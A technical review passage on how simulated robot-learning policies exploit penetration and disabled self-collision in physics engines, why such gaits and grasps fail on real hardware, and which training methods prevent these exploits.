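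The set-up allows this. The giver never opens its hand, so the receiver has to pull the object free, and an object that passes through the giver's fingers is also free. The reward used a yes-or-no signal for contact, so a finger deep inside the object would count the same as one on its surface. But the total doesn't separate runs with clipping from runs without it, or show that training favoured clipping. The study used no real robot.

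Other handover tests are stricter. *HandoverSim* (2022), a simulated benchmark in which a robot takes objects from a person, fails a run if any part of the robot touches the person's hand. This rule can catch a gripper that reaches through the giver's fingers, but it doesn't by itself rule out an object passing through them, because it covers only contact between the robot and the hand.

#### A policy that worked on hardware

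The policy in *RobustDexGrasp* (2025) learned to grasp in RaiSim, and its success test doesn't check for penetration either. A grasp succeeds if the hand lifts the object 10 cm and holds it for at least five seconds. In simulation, the policy succeeded on 97.0% of almost 248,000 objects. On a real robot arm with a four-fingered Allegro hand, it succeeded 94.6% of the time.

A policy that relied heavily on overlap would be unlikely to do this well with solid objects. The simulation and hardware tests used different objects, so the small difference between the two rates doesn't precisely measure how much performance the policy lost on hardware. Still, the result shows that a policy can learn physically sound grasps even when its success test can't detect grasps that rely on overlap.

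### What grasping studies measure

The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, published in October 2026, covers 113 methods. Among the papers for which it could determine the answer, only about 12% report anything about whether the contact is physically plausible. No paper in the survey reports how far the hand sank into the object, as measured in the physics simulation that ran the policy. *D-Grasp* comes closest, with two figures. The first is zero penetration inside RaiSim, which the survey attributes to how the simulator is built. The second comes from meshes that the simulator didn't use.

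Rewards have the same gap. Among 21 methods for turning an object within the hand, the survey finds three whose reward includes any measure of contact between hand and object, and none whose reward includes penetration. One method penalises penetration when it prepares the motions that the policy will imitate, but not during training. Outside the survey's main subject, Tang and colleagues' training method for peg insertion does take penetration depth into account.

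TopoRetarget and DexTrack both follow the habit, noted earlier, of checking for penetration only in the motions that a policy imitates. TopoRetarget, which transfers human movements to robot hands, reports the maximum penetration depth and the share of frames with penetration deeper than 2 mm, but it doesn't repeat these measurements after a policy has learned to follow the movements. DexTrack defines a measure of penetration depth but applies it only to its input motions. It presents its policy's tolerance of "severe hand-object penetrations" in those inputs as a sign of robustness.

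The recorded motions can already contain overlap between the hand and the object. Many methods copy human joint angles to a robot hand and measure the error at each joint, without checking where the fingertip ends up relative to the object. For a finger 10 cm long, errors of 3° at each of three joints can move the tip by about 9 mm, more than the thickness of many thin objects. Some datasets also treat penetration as contact. ARCTIC, a dataset of two-handed movements, labels a point on the hand as touching an object even if the point has passed through the object's surface.

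A policy that imitates such a motion may press into the object because it is rewarded for matching the recorded pose. This could look like a penetration exploit even if the overlap doesn't help the policy hold anything. Replaying the policy with solid bodies would show whether the grasp depends on the overlap.

No depth limit alone can establish whether a grasp is sound. The survey proposes reporting how often penetration exceeds 2 mm, but describes this threshold as a convention among simulation researchers. Human grasps in GRAB, another set of recorded movements, have an average penetration depth of 3.25 mm by a similar measure, even though the real fingers stayed outside the objects. Real fingertips flatten when they press on an object, and a recorded hand model may not reproduce this, so some overlap can appear even in a sound grasp.

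The survey's counts are lower bounds because it may have missed measurements that some papers report. Its search also missed *D-Grasp*, which the survey's author added three weeks after the cutoff, and the author expects that other relevant work is missing too. So the lack of reported penetration isn't evidence that policies avoid it. For most published grasps, the success rate shows that the object stayed in the simulated hand, but readers have no figure for how deeply the fingers penetrated it.

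## Policies trained with self-collision switched off

If a collision filter covers a robot's two legs, the simulator applies no contact force when one leg enters the other, whereas it does apply one when a fingertip sinks into a simulated mug. Some robot models come with these filters, and someone who trains a policy on one of them may not realise which parts can pass through each other.

### How simulators decide which parts can touch

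MuJoCo gives each collision shape two 32-bit numbers, `contype` and `conaffinity`. Two shapes can collide if the same bit is set in the `contype` of one and the `conaffinity` of the other. The developer andrewkaufman explains in *Respect collision filtering from the contype & conaffinity algorithm*, a request to the makers of Newton, that MuJoCo first rules out contact within a single rigid part and between a part and its direct neighbour in the robot's chain of joints. Both numbers default to 1, so all remaining pairs can collide.

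A modeler can turn off self-collision by giving every shape on the robot a `contype` of 1 and a `conaffinity` of 0, and giving the floor a `conaffinity` of 1. The foot's `contype` then matches the floor's `conaffinity`, so the floor holds the robot up. Neither leg's `contype` matches the other's `conaffinity`, so the legs pass through each other.

A model can also turn specific contacts on or off. An exclusion turns off contact between all the shapes on one part of the robot and all those on another. An explicit pair lets two shapes collide regardless of their `contype` and `conaffinity` values. If a model sets all those values to zero and lists a few explicit pairs, the simulator ignores all contacts except those between the listed pairs.

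On NVIDIA's developer forum, jcollins reported in *Shadow Hand model self collisions* that the hand's fingers passed through each other although self-collision was on. The answer was that the model takes its contacts from a list of pairs in a MuJoCo file, and the list does not cover every part of the hand.

Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, has a self-collision switch for each robot. When it is on, all the robot's parts can collide with each other except direct neighbours, and the user can specify other pairs to ignore. Isaac Sim's file format has no equivalent of contype and conaffinity, the two numbers MuJoCo uses to filter collisions, so anyone who converts a MuJoCo model has to translate them into explicit filters.

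PyBullet leaves self-collision off unless the user loads the robot with the flag `URDF_USE_SELF_COLLISION`. Other flags control contact between a part and its neighbours, but setting only the one that excludes direct neighbours leaves self-collision off, so a robot's arms can pass through its body.

### Which training bodies ignore self-contact

The settings differ even among the standard bodies that researchers use to compare learning algorithms:

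| Robot model | Contact between its own parts |
|---|---|
| Walker, DeepMind Control Suite | Off |
| Half-cheetah, DeepMind Control Suite | On, except between direct neighbours |
| Walker and half-cheetah, OpenAI Gym | Off |
| A1 quadruped and Cassie biped, `legged_gym` | Off |
| ANYmal C quadruped, `legged_gym` | Off for rough ground, on for flat ground |

The two half-cheetahs share a name and a shape, but only the Control Suite's version prevents its front and back legs from crossing. Switching off self-collision makes more sense for the walkers, because they move in a single vertical plane and their legs have to pass each other at every step, as a real robot's legs do side by side.

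`legged_gym` leaves self-collision on by default, but most of its supplied robot configurations turn it off. The setting is easy to misread because it is a bit filter, where 1 turns self-collision off and 0 turns it on.

A simulator can also miss contacts that the filter allows. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the Control Suite's tasks for MJX and limited the half-cheetah to six contact points and four pairs of shapes to save time. If floor contacts use up these limits, the simulator may leave out a contact between the legs. *MuJoCo Playground* also switched off contact for the fish and the six-link swimmer.

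### Why engineers switch it off

Collision shapes are usually simpler than the parts they represent, and simple shapes often overlap where the real parts fit together. In a simulated hand, a rubber pad on the little finger may reach a few millimetres into the palm. The contact solver applies forces to separate the pad and palm, but the joints hold them in place. These constraints conflict, so the hand shakes or flies apart.

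Ignoring collisions between directly connected links solves only part of this problem, because some links that almost touch are several joints apart. A robot's hip often has three motors in a row, so there can be three joints between the pelvis and the thigh.

NVIDIA's *Tutorial 4* demonstrates the problem on a five-fingered Inspire Hand. The hand is stable with self-collision off, but its links move erratically once the user switches it on. The little finger steadies when the user filters out collisions between the palm and the finger's lower pad, and between the finger's lower link and upper pad. The other fingers remain unstable until the user does the same for their overlapping pairs. NVIDIA warns that too few filters can make the hand unstable and too many can let its parts pass through each other.

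NVIDIA's *Robot Self-Collision Detector*, a tool in Isaac Sim, lists the pairs of robot parts that overlap in the robot's current pose. Users can filter a pair, reshape its collision geometry or change the starting pose. Reshaping takes more work than filtering, but it preserves contact in poses where the real parts could touch. If self-collision is off, the tool finds no overlaps, so an empty list doesn't show that the collision shapes are clear of each other.

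#### The cost of checking every pair

Speed is the other reason for filtering. MJX uses a compiler that requires array sizes to be fixed in advance, so its computing time grows with the number of possible contacts, even if few occur. Zakka and colleagues listed this as a limitation and expected more flexible software such as Warp to remove it.

In November 2026, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, measured how much the choice of MuJoCo version matters. They used a model of the Unitree G1 humanoid from mjlab, a robot-learning framework that runs on MuJoCo Warp. The model has 34 collision shapes. Together with the floor they form 595 pairs, of which 502 remain as candidates for contact. The researchers compared this model with one that keeps only the 14 pairs between the feet and the floor. With 4,096 robots running in parallel on a graphics processor, or eight on a conventional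 processor, they measured these speeds:

| Version of MuJoCo | Steps per second, full self-collision | Steps per second, foot-floor contact only |
|---|---|---|
| MJX | 7,870 | 68,343 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 338,543 | 352,790 |
| Conventional processor | 8,296 | 8,623 |

With 1,024 to 8,192 robots in parallel, removing the other contacts made MJX 4.9 to 9.4 times faster. It changed the speed of MuJoCo Warp and the conventional version by less than 5%. MJX checks all 502 pairs at every step, whereas MuJoCo Warp first discards pairs that are far apart. For 8,192 robots, MJX needed 16.6 GiB of memory with full self-collision and 2.6 GiB without it. MuJoCo Warp needed about 3 GiB either way.

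One of Al-Hafez and colleagues' policies needed 153 million training steps. At the speeds in the table, simulating that many steps in MJX would take 5.4 hours with full self-collision and 37 minutes with foot-floor contact only. In MuJoCo Warp, the same change would save less than 20 seconds out of about seven and a half minutes. Speed is therefore a strong reason to filter collisions in MJX, but letting a humanoid's legs pass through each other gains little speed in MuJoCo Warp. Shapes that overlap at rest are filtered for stability, so the reason for filtering them still applies in both simulators.

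The measurements understate how much self-contact slows simulation, because the simulated robots received zero actions throughout and their limbs were unlikely to collide. The test therefore mostly measured the time needed to look for self-contact. An untrained policy that flails the robot's arms would also give the solver contacts to resolve. The test covered only one humanoid on one graphics card, and a hand with many closely spaced fingers could behave differently.

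Still, they trained whole-body policies with self-collision on. For each of two humanoids, 4,096 simulated copies learned to follow 40 recorded motions in about 50 minutes. Another policy, trained in the same environment on a larger set of motions, performed a 43-second dance routine on a real AgiBot X2 Ultra.

### What a policy can gain

The legs can pass through each other without resistance, so a policy can gradually learn to cross them during training by moving the feet slightly closer together whenever doing so improves the score.

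In the simplest model of walking, an inverted pendulum that tips from one foot to the other, sideways sway is proportional to the distance between the feet. A reward for keeping the body steady therefore favours a narrow stance. Solid feet and shins limit how narrow the stance can be, because one leg has to get past the other. With self-collision off, the robot can place both feet on the same line and swing each leg straight through the other.

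An arm that passes through the torso can take a shorter path from one side of the body to the other. Pulling both arms into the torso also makes fast turns easier by bringing their mass closer to the robot's axis of rotation. A motion that relies on either effect would look efficient in the reward figures.

With self-collision off, two fingertips of a robot hand can overlap and press on the same spot of a small object that has room for only one. The finished hand in NVIDIA's tutorial includes extra collision filters, for instance on fingertips and pads, purely to save computing time. If a filter turns off collisions between two different fingers, a policy can put both in the same place.

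PianoMime, which teaches a pair of simulated hands to play the piano from videos of human players, has an option to turn off contact between the hands. With contact off, one hand can reach through the other to play a key, which makes passages easier if real hands would have to move out of each other's way. The option alone isn't evidence that a trained policy did this.

Policies that imitate recorded movements can also learn to overlap body parts from their reference motions. A robot's limbs are thicker or shorter than a person's, and Al-Hafez and colleagues note that transferring human motion by geometry alone can produce poses in which the robot collides with itself. With self-collision off, a policy can follow these poses exactly and earn the full reward for accuracy. Al-Hafez and colleagues run the physics engine during the transfer, with contacts on, to make such poses less likely.

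Replaying a policy with self-collision on can show whether it depends on overlap between the robot's limbs. Any collision shapes that overlap at rest need to be repaired first so that they don't destabilise the robot. Logged contact forces don't reveal the overlap, because the simulator records no force for pairs it ignores, but a separate calculation of the distances between the limbs would.

Switching self-collision on doesn't rule out exploits. Sims's creatures jumped by striking two of their own corners together, which worked only because of an error in the collision code. When a filter turns self-collision off, a policy can pass its legs through each other even though the filter is working as intended.

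### Evidence from real robots

A policy trained with most contacts filtered out can still work on hardware. Zakka and colleagues trained walking policies with what they describe as a reduced collision model of only the feet. The policies ran without further training on a Unitree Go1 quadruped and three humanoids: the Unitree G1, the Booster T1 and the Berkeley Humanoid. The G1 and the T1 walked and turned stably on ordinary indoor floors, though the paper gives no success rates for either.

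The reward probably helped to keep the legs apart. It favours joint angles close to the robot's normal stance and a set rhythm of foot movement, and a policy gains little on either by crossing the legs. Training for handstands and for getting up after a fall, where limbs fold close to the body, used a full collision model.

The walking model may also have included some self-collision. Al-Hafez and colleagues rebuilt the G1 task from a later release and count five explicit contact pairs. They also report that the robot reaches the supplied limit of eight contacts when it stands, which fits one flat sole per foot with four contact points each. If so, two of the five pairs are between the feet and the floor, and the other three may cover contact between the legs. The success on hardware is therefore good evidence that a policy can be trained without most contact pairs, but weaker evidence that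 it can be trained without any self-collision.

*Embrace Collisions* (Zhuang and Zhao, 2025) reports that humanoids are commonly trained with only foot contact. This removes self-contact and the rest of the body's contact with its surroundings, so a simulated knee or hand can sink through the floor. Zhuang and Zhao needed those contacts because they wanted a G1 to roll on the ground and get up again. They trained with simplified shapes for the whole body and then ran the policy on the real robot. In one breakdance move, the simulated robot stood up using only its leg and knee, but the real one lost balance and had to use its hands. The result still shows that whole-body contact with simple shapes can be accurate enough for difficult motions.

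#### Collisions with other causes

A robot's feet can collide on hardware for reasons other than the simulator's collision filter. In *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback*, Singh, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a first policy for the humanoid HRP-5P in MuJoCo, where each motor delivered exactly the torque that its controller requested. The real motors did not, and the robot's feet tended to knock together as the swinging leg landed.

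A second policy was trained with simulated torque errors but received no measurement of the torque the motors actually produced. On the robot, the feet still collided, and the leg swung considerably faster than before. The third policy was trained with the same errors and also received the measured motor current, from which it could estimate the torque. With this policy, the feet did not collide, and the robot walked several metres.

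Singh and colleagues attribute the collisions to poor torque tracking. A policy that keeps its feet a centimetre apart in simulation can still make them collide on a robot whose leg misses its target by two centimetres. Switching on self-collision prevents overlap in the simulator, but it doesn't by itself make the policy leave room for such errors.

When Zakka and colleagues ran a cube-turning policy on a real LEAP hand, the index finger and thumb occasionally interlocked. They blame the flex of the low-cost hand, but suggest that more accurate collision shapes could reduce such failures. Neither this case nor the HRP-5P case links a hardware failure to disabled self-collision. A direct test would be to train two policies that differ only in whether self-collision was enabled during training, then run both on the same robot, where a collision can damage parts or stall a motor.

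### Alternatives to full contact

The simplest way to discourage limbs from colliding without simulating the forces between them is to end the training episode when they touch. In *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots*, Rudin, Kolvenbach and colleagues (2021) did this for SpaceBok, a 22 kg four-legged robot that turns itself in flight by swinging its legs. The feet weigh 330 g each and have to move fast, so a collision between legs is a serious risk. Each self-collision also incurred a large penalty, because a policy collecting negative rewards could otherwise benefit from ending the episode early.

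This method still needs collision detection for the relevant pairs, since a filtered pair can't end an episode. But it doesn't need an accurate contact force, because the simulation stops before the force can affect the motion.

Ending an episode at first contact treats a one-millimetre near miss the same as a ten-centimetre gap. To make the policy keep a greater distance, Rudin and colleagues placed an invisible sphere around each foot. The spheres could collide with the legs and with each other, but not with the robot's body or the ground, so they didn't interfere with landing. A leg that came near a foot hit the sphere first, which kept the feet further apart and left room for errors on the real robot.

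The team trained the policies in MuJoCo and ran them on SpaceBok at a European Space Agency facility. The robot floated on a nearly frictionless platform and turned, jumped and landed in two dimensions. The researchers report no comparison without the spheres, so the experiment doesn't show how many collisions the spheres prevented.

Singh and colleagues retrained their first HRP-5P policy with a rule that ended an episode when the feet came within 0.2 m of each other. The feet no longer collided on the robot, but torque tracking became unstable in parts of the motion and the joints made an audible noise. The wider stance prevented the collisions but did not correct the motor error that caused them. The policy with current feedback avoided both the collisions and the noise.

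A distance penalty is more gradual. If *d* is the gap between two limbs and *d*₀ is the desired margin, the reward can lose

*w* · max(0, *d*₀ − *d*)

at each step, where *w* sets the strength of the penalty. The policy loses nothing while the limbs are further apart than *d*₀, and steadily more as they approach and overlap. If *d* is a signed distance, the penalty keeps growing with penetration depth, so the policy has a reason to separate limbs that have already crossed. A distance between the limbs' centres works less well because it starts to grow again once one limb has passed through the other.

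A policy can still learn to cross its legs despite a penalty if doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. ConCent, which prunes contacts to save time, therefore also ends the episode when penetration becomes severe. Engineers can apply both the penalty and early termination to a few likely collisions, such as foot against foot and foot against shin, with much less computation than checking every pair in MJX. The choice of pairs still matters, because a policy that can't cross its feet may learn to exploit an arm passing through the torso.

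## Why such gaits and grasps fail on rigid hardware

If a policy relies on overlap in the simulator, contact with a real floor, object or limb will produce different forces at different times. Researchers have published almost no recordings of such a policy failing on a robot, but mechanics predicts much of what would happen.

### A bounce without a spring

The 50 kg robot in the earlier example drops with stiff legs from 1.4 cm onto four undamped contact springs. It reaches the floor at 0.52 m/s, sinks 30 mm, takes off after 0.14 seconds and spends 0.11 seconds in the air. A policy trained on this floor learns to time its commands to this bounce, so the legs push while the feet are deep in the floor and swing forward during the flight.

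On a hard floor, the rhythm breaks at the first landing. If the robot rebounded as weakly as the acrylic cube in Acosta and colleagues' tosses, it would rise 0.2 mm and stay in the air for 13 ms, which is shorter than the 20 ms between commands at 50 commands per second. The legs would then swing forward while the feet still carried the robot's weight, so the feet would drag, and friction would slow the robot and tip it forwards. The policy does respond to what the robot senses, but it would have had little training in correcting this problem, because a leg would rarely have swung forward with its foot loaded during training.

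The impact is also sharper. The springy floor stops the robot over 30 mm with an average force of about 720 N. On a rigid floor, if the foot pads and legs give only 5 mm in total, the average force is about 1,860 N and the robot stops in roughly 20 ms instead of 70. Bending the knees would soften the landing, but the policy didn't need to learn this because the springy floor cushioned the robot. It also hasn't learned to make the motors supply the roughly 7 J that each hop now requires.

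### A finger that stops at the surface

A real fingertip stops at the surface of an object that a simulated one would sink into, which changes where the hand touches the object and how firmly it holds it. In the earlier example, a fingertip pressing with 20 N sank 8 mm into a 0.1 kg object at MuJoCo's default settings. For a finger 10 cm long, 8 mm is almost 5° of rotation at the base joint. When the tip stops early, the finger's other joints may keep closing, so a different part of the finger may touch the object.

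Penetration also changes the leverage of contact forces. If the simulator places the contact point 4 mm inside a 3 cm block, a force along the surface acts 11 mm from the block's centre. On the real block, the same force acts 15 mm from the centre and produces 36% more torque, so a motion that turned the simulated block by the right amount turns the real one too far.

In simulation, a finger segment that has penetrated an object can support it from inside. A real finger can't enter a rigid object, so two opposing fingers have to hold it by friction. For a 0.5 kg object and a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 N. A policy may never have learned to squeeze that hard if the object couldn't fall in simulation.

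#### Targets inside the object

The effect of the squeeze on rigid hardware depends on how the policy controls the motors. Many policies command positions instead of forces. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) trained a policy that turns a cube in a four-fingered robot hand by setting a target angle for each of 16 joints. A controller then applies a motor torque that increases with the difference between the target and measured angles. To keep pressing, the hand needs target angles that would place the finger inside the object, as in Lin and colleagues' grasps, although the finger itself stays outside.

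Let *e* be the distance from the surface to the target, and *k*ₜ the stiffness that the controller gives the fingertip. A real finger on a rigid object presses with

*F* = *k*ₜ*e*,

up to the motor's limit. In a simulator with contact stiffness *k*, the finger sinks in until the two forces balance, which uses up part of the difference. The real finger therefore presses harder than the simulated one by a factor of 1 + *k*ₜ/*k*.

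The fingertip that sank 8 mm under 20 N had a contact stiffness of 2,500 N/m. If the controller stiffness *k*ₜ is 1,000 N/m, the fingertip's target lay 28 mm beyond the surface, and the real finger presses with 28 N. If *k*ₜ is 5,000 N/m, the real finger presses with 60 N, three times the simulated force. The extra force may crush the object, make it shoot out of the grip or overload the motors.

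The opposite happens when the overlap itself produced the gripping force, as in a simulated test that starts with the fingertips already inside the object. Real fingers start at the surface with no position error, so they don't grip.

### Limbs that collide

When one simulated leg passes through the other, it meets no resistance. On the robot, a 0.5 kg foot moving at 2 m/s has 1 J of kinetic energy, and if the other shin stops it within 1 mm, the average force is 1,000 N. That may be enough to crack a plastic cover or damage a gearbox.

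The controller makes the collision worse. Its target is still on the far side of the other leg, so the motor keeps pushing without turning, possibly at its torque limit. A stalled motor does no mechanical work, so all of its electrical power turns into heat. The foot also has not reached its landing point, so the robot is likely to fall.

Larger robots reach their torque limits at smaller angular errors. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if every dimension of a robot grows by a factor *c*, the joint stiffness it needs grows as *c*⁴, but the available motor torque grows only as *c*³. A robot twice as large would therefore saturate its motors at half the angular error.

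Even successful policies wear out hardware. Handa and colleagues filtered their policy's commands to keep the motion gentle, but cables in the hand still burned, once producing visible smoke, and the hand had to sit idle for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials. A policy that regularly drove fingers into each other would probably damage the hand sooner.

### Simulators against real impacts

These examples assume perfectly rigid surfaces, which real robots don't have. Acosta and colleagues measured how well simulators reproduce real contact. They started each simulation from a state recorded just before an impact and compared the motion that followed with the recording.

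For the cube tosses, each simulator was tuned to minimise the combined squared errors in position and rotation over the whole toss. Drake and Bullet came closer to the real motion than MuJoCo (see the earlier table), but rotation errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 21 degrees. In some tosses the real cube bounced and settled on another face, while the cube in Drake or Bullet slid without tipping. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but its impacts were softer and longer, with deeper penetration and lower peak forces.

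The second data set consists of 22 jump landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues fed the recorded motor torques into Drake and MuJoCo, so no controller could correct the simulated motion, and compared the simulated and recorded motion over 50 ms around the first impact. They left out Bullet because it could not represent the inertia of the motors and gearboxes. The error measure weighted joint positions and speeds to emphasise the motion of the whole body. MuJoCo, the least accurate simulator for the cube, did better here, with an error of 30.0 compared with Drake's 38.0. Both closely reproduced the pelvis's vertical speed throughout the impact. Both were least accurate when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet. The simulated robot then twisted too much, possibly because its feet touched the ground at single points, which cannot resist twisting as a real sole can.

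The settings that best matched Cassie's landings were soft. In Drake, the best stiffness was 9,400 N/m, lower than the 12,000 N/m of the floor that the ETH quadruped used as a trampoline. The two contacts differ in their damping. With the fitted value of 3 s/m, Drake's contact force vanishes once the surfaces separate faster than 0.33 m/s, so the floor could throw a passive robot up less than 6 mm. MuJoCo's best damping for Cassie was also more than three times the critical value. Many other settings fitted nearly as well, so these numbers don't describe Cassie's feet precisely. Still, they suggest that a soft contact can be realistic if it returns little energy. Acosta and colleagues attribute the softness to Cassie's rubber foot pads and other parts of the robot that give under load, which spread real impacts over tens of milliseconds.

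The results show that a well-tuned simulator can predict ordinary impacts. But a tossed cube has no controller, and Cassie's jumps came from a controller that was not trained to earn reward in these simulators. A policy trained that way may favour the very motions that the simulator predicts badly.

### Policies that fit their simulator too closely

Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, examined this with three small robot arms that act as fingers and push a cylinder along a path. They trained three policies in MuJoCo. One trained with the cylinder's true mass of 0.34 kg, another with a wrong mass of 0.4 kg, and the last with masses that varied around 0.4 kg. Each policy then ran ten times in a simulation with the true mass and ten times on the real arms, with these average distances from the target:

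| Mass in training | Simulation | Real arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 kg | 2.10 cm | 2.33 cm |
| 0.4 kg | 2.65 cm | 3.40 cm |
| Varied around 0.4 kg | 2.15 cm | 2.52 cm |

All three comparisons used the same simulator and arms, yet the loss on hardware ranged from 0.23 to 0.75 cm, so the gap between simulation and reality depends on the policy as well as the simulator. Lowrey and colleagues hypothesise that policies over-fit to the model they train on and exploit its specifics. Their policies were simple linear functions of the sensor readings, and a neural network has far more capacity to over-fit in this way.

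The experiment varied mass, not contact, so it is only indirect evidence about penetration. The policy trained with the true mass worked well on the arms even though the team had not accurately identified the contact settings for the soft silicone fingertips.

### When softness does no harm

Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from legged robots in *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*. They controlled two types of Unitree quadruped and a full-sized Unitree humanoid with predictive control, which uses a simulator to plan the next fraction of a second, executes the start of the plan, measures the robot's state and plans again. One quadruped walked on its hind legs. The simulated feet sank moderately into the ground, but the team reports that this caused no problems on the real robots.

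At MuJoCo's default settings, the simulated feet slipped even when a quadruped was standing still, and the planner responded with jerky commands that could have been dangerous on hardware. Zhang and colleagues solved this by raising `impratio`, a setting that makes friction stiffer relative to the normal force, from 1 to 100. This doubled planning time from about 10 to 20 ms, which was still fast enough.

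The finding about penetration comes from the team's experience. The paper gives no penetration depths and no comparison with harder contact, and two of its authors helped to develop MuJoCo. The finding also doesn't apply directly to learned policies. The planner looked only 0.35 seconds ahead in most tasks and replanned from the robot's measured state about 50 times per second, so it soon replaced any plan based on a wrong prediction of the floor's force. A learned policy also responds to measurements, but how it responds is fixed after training, and it has had billions of simulated steps to build a gait around the floor's behaviour.

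Le Lidec and colleagues also used predictive control, on a simulated quadruped whose speed depended on the contact model only on rough, slippery ground. On flat ground, with a friction coefficient of 0.9, its feet mostly did not slide. On the rough ground, where the coefficient was 0.3, some models misrepresented sliding contacts, and a solver that treats contacts one at a time sometimes stopped before it converged. Errors in sliding therefore seem to matter more than slight penetration for controllers that keep replanning. Successful transfers with smoothed contact show that learned policies can also tolerate softness.

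### Finding the cause of a failed transfer

When researchers have identified why a policy works in simulation but fails on a robot, the cause has usually been perception or the motors. Contact is easy to blame, and the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes most explanations of such failures as "attribution without measurement".

In *PGDG* (2026), a typical case from two-armed manipulation, most of the robot's failures came from objects slipping. *PGDG* attributes this to friction and contact compliance. The real cardboard gave way and its edges rounded, while the simulated object was rigid. This explanation is plausible, but it is the reverse of a penetration exploit, because the real object was softer than the simulated one. Confirming it would require repeating the trials with a stiffer box of the same size, weight and surface.

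*ConCent* is more relevant to exploits. It restricts a policy to the sequence of contacts seen in a real demonstration. Its policies transferred to hardware on tasks such as insertion, while unrestricted policies did not transfer reliably. The unrestricted policies may have failed because they exploited unrealistic contacts. But a demonstration also shows how to do the task, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of that guidance from the benefit of preventing exploits.

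Errors in modelling the joints can by themselves make a robot fall. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested policies in simulation after changing parts of the robot model. Three of the policies had trained with randomly varied physical settings, a common way to prepare for modelling errors. When the test added stiffness to the joints, two of these collapsed and the third did not move forward. On a real robot, such a failure could easily be mistaken for a contact problem. The study also tested softer ground, but combined it with uneven terrain and altered feet, so the results don't isolate the effect of softness.

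#### Penetration that came from the camera

Visible penetration can also come from errors in estimating an object's position. Handa and colleagues recorded states of the real hand and cube and played them back in simulation, where the bodies sometimes overlapped. They trace the overlap to the camera system that estimated the cube's position, though *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that readers often blame the contact model. On simulated test images, the system's average errors along the three axes were 1.9, 4.1 and 6.9 mm. An error of that size can make a cube that is only touching a finger appear several millimetres inside the finger. The errors also kept the team from calibrating the simulated cube's physical settings against the real cube.

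The paper's policies did worse on hardware than in simulation. A policy trained with manually chosen variations reached an average of 35 target orientations in a row in simulation but only about 15 on the real hand. The paper suggests inaccurate position estimates, too little variety in training or a faulty thumb as reasons its best policies fell short of an earlier OpenAI system, but it doesn't test these explanations separately.

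#### Isolating contact

To show that contact causes the failure, an experiment has to change the contact and keep the policy, motors and sensors the same. For a bouncing gait, one could run the policy on a hard floor and on a sprung platform that matches the simulated floor. If the robot falls only on the hard floor, the floor's response is the cause. If it falls on both, the motors or sensors are more likely causes. Singh and colleagues' single hard-floor trial of a policy trained on soft contact comes close to this test.

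A second experiment would compare policies on the robot after training them with either soft or hard contact and keeping everything else equal. It would need several policies of each kind because Handa and colleagues found that policies trained from different random seeds performed alike in simulation but quite differently on the real hand. It would also need many trials, since their best policy averaged between 20.8 and 27.8 consecutive successes on different days.

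Researchers can isolate contact more precisely in simulation. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, record every physics step of an episode, replay it exactly and then change one solver setting just before a suspicious event. In one episode, a learned policy placed a can in a basket, and PhysX computed a deep overlap between two surfaces that were not touching. The correction threw the can out at 22 m/s, and the benchmark counted the episode as a policy failure.

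Zhou and colleagues found 59 episodes with such events across five container tasks. They replayed each episode with the same actions but limited the speed of the correction to 1 m/s around the event. Of the 40 episodes that had originally failed, 21 succeeded on replay, and of the 19 that had succeeded, 10 failed. As a control, they applied the same limit to 133 episodes without such events, and no outcome changed.

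The results of these tests depend on when the limit is on. When the team kept it on for whole episodes and let the policy react, the policy's success rate on one task fell from 90% to 50%. Changing a contact setting can therefore itself cause failures.

Contact errors explain only some of the disagreement between simulated and real results. In the benchmark with the can and basket, repairing the collision code made the simulated ranking of five policies match their ranking on a real robot. In another benchmark, RoboDojo, correcting for the faulty episodes did not change the simulated ranking of eight policies, and its correlation with their real success rates stayed at 0.81.

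## Training and simulation methods that prevent penetration exploits

Training reinforces a penetration exploit only if the simulator lets bodies overlap and the policy earns more reward when they do. Engineers can change the reward or the contact model so that overlap no longer increases reward, or they can restrict the policy to contacts that worked in a real demonstration. Each approach still allows some exploits, and only a few robot experiments isolate the effect of a single method.

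### Penalising penetration during training

The simulation-aware policy update, which Tang and colleagues developed for their peg-insertion robot, leaves the physics unchanged. It uses the depth measurement described earlier to decide how much each episode should count in training:

1. Find *d*ₘₐₓ, the greatest depth inside the socket's walls of any of the 1,000 points sampled from the peg. A point's depth is its distance from the nearest surface of the socket.
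2. If *d*ₘₐₓ is more than 1 mm, leave the episode's return (its total reward) out of the policy update.
3. Otherwise, multiply the return by *w* = 1 − tanh(*d*ₘₐₓ/ε).

The scale ε sets how quickly the weight falls with depth. If ε is 1 mm and an episode earns a return of 200 with a maximum depth of 0.5 mm, the hyperbolic tangent of 0.5 is 0.46, so the weight is 0.54 and the episode counts as 108. Another episode with a return of 150 and a maximum depth of 0.1 mm has a weight of 0.90 and counts as 135, so training favours the cleaner insertion. An episode with a depth of 1.2 mm doesn't count, regardless of its return.

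The weight acts as a penalty only if returns are positive. Tang and colleagues' insertion reward is the negative logarithm of an average distance between the peg and its goal, which is positive for any distance below one unit. But their reward for picking and placing is a negative distance. Halving a negative return makes it larger, so the same rule would favour penetration in those tasks.

To test the method, the team trained insertion policies in four ways: with no penetration check, with only the 1 mm cut-off, with only the weight, and with both. They ran each in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. The policies trained with both succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6% of trials, depending on how much penetration the team allowed in a success. The other three versions stayed at or below 40%, whether the team counted every success or only those with less than 0.5 mm of penetration.

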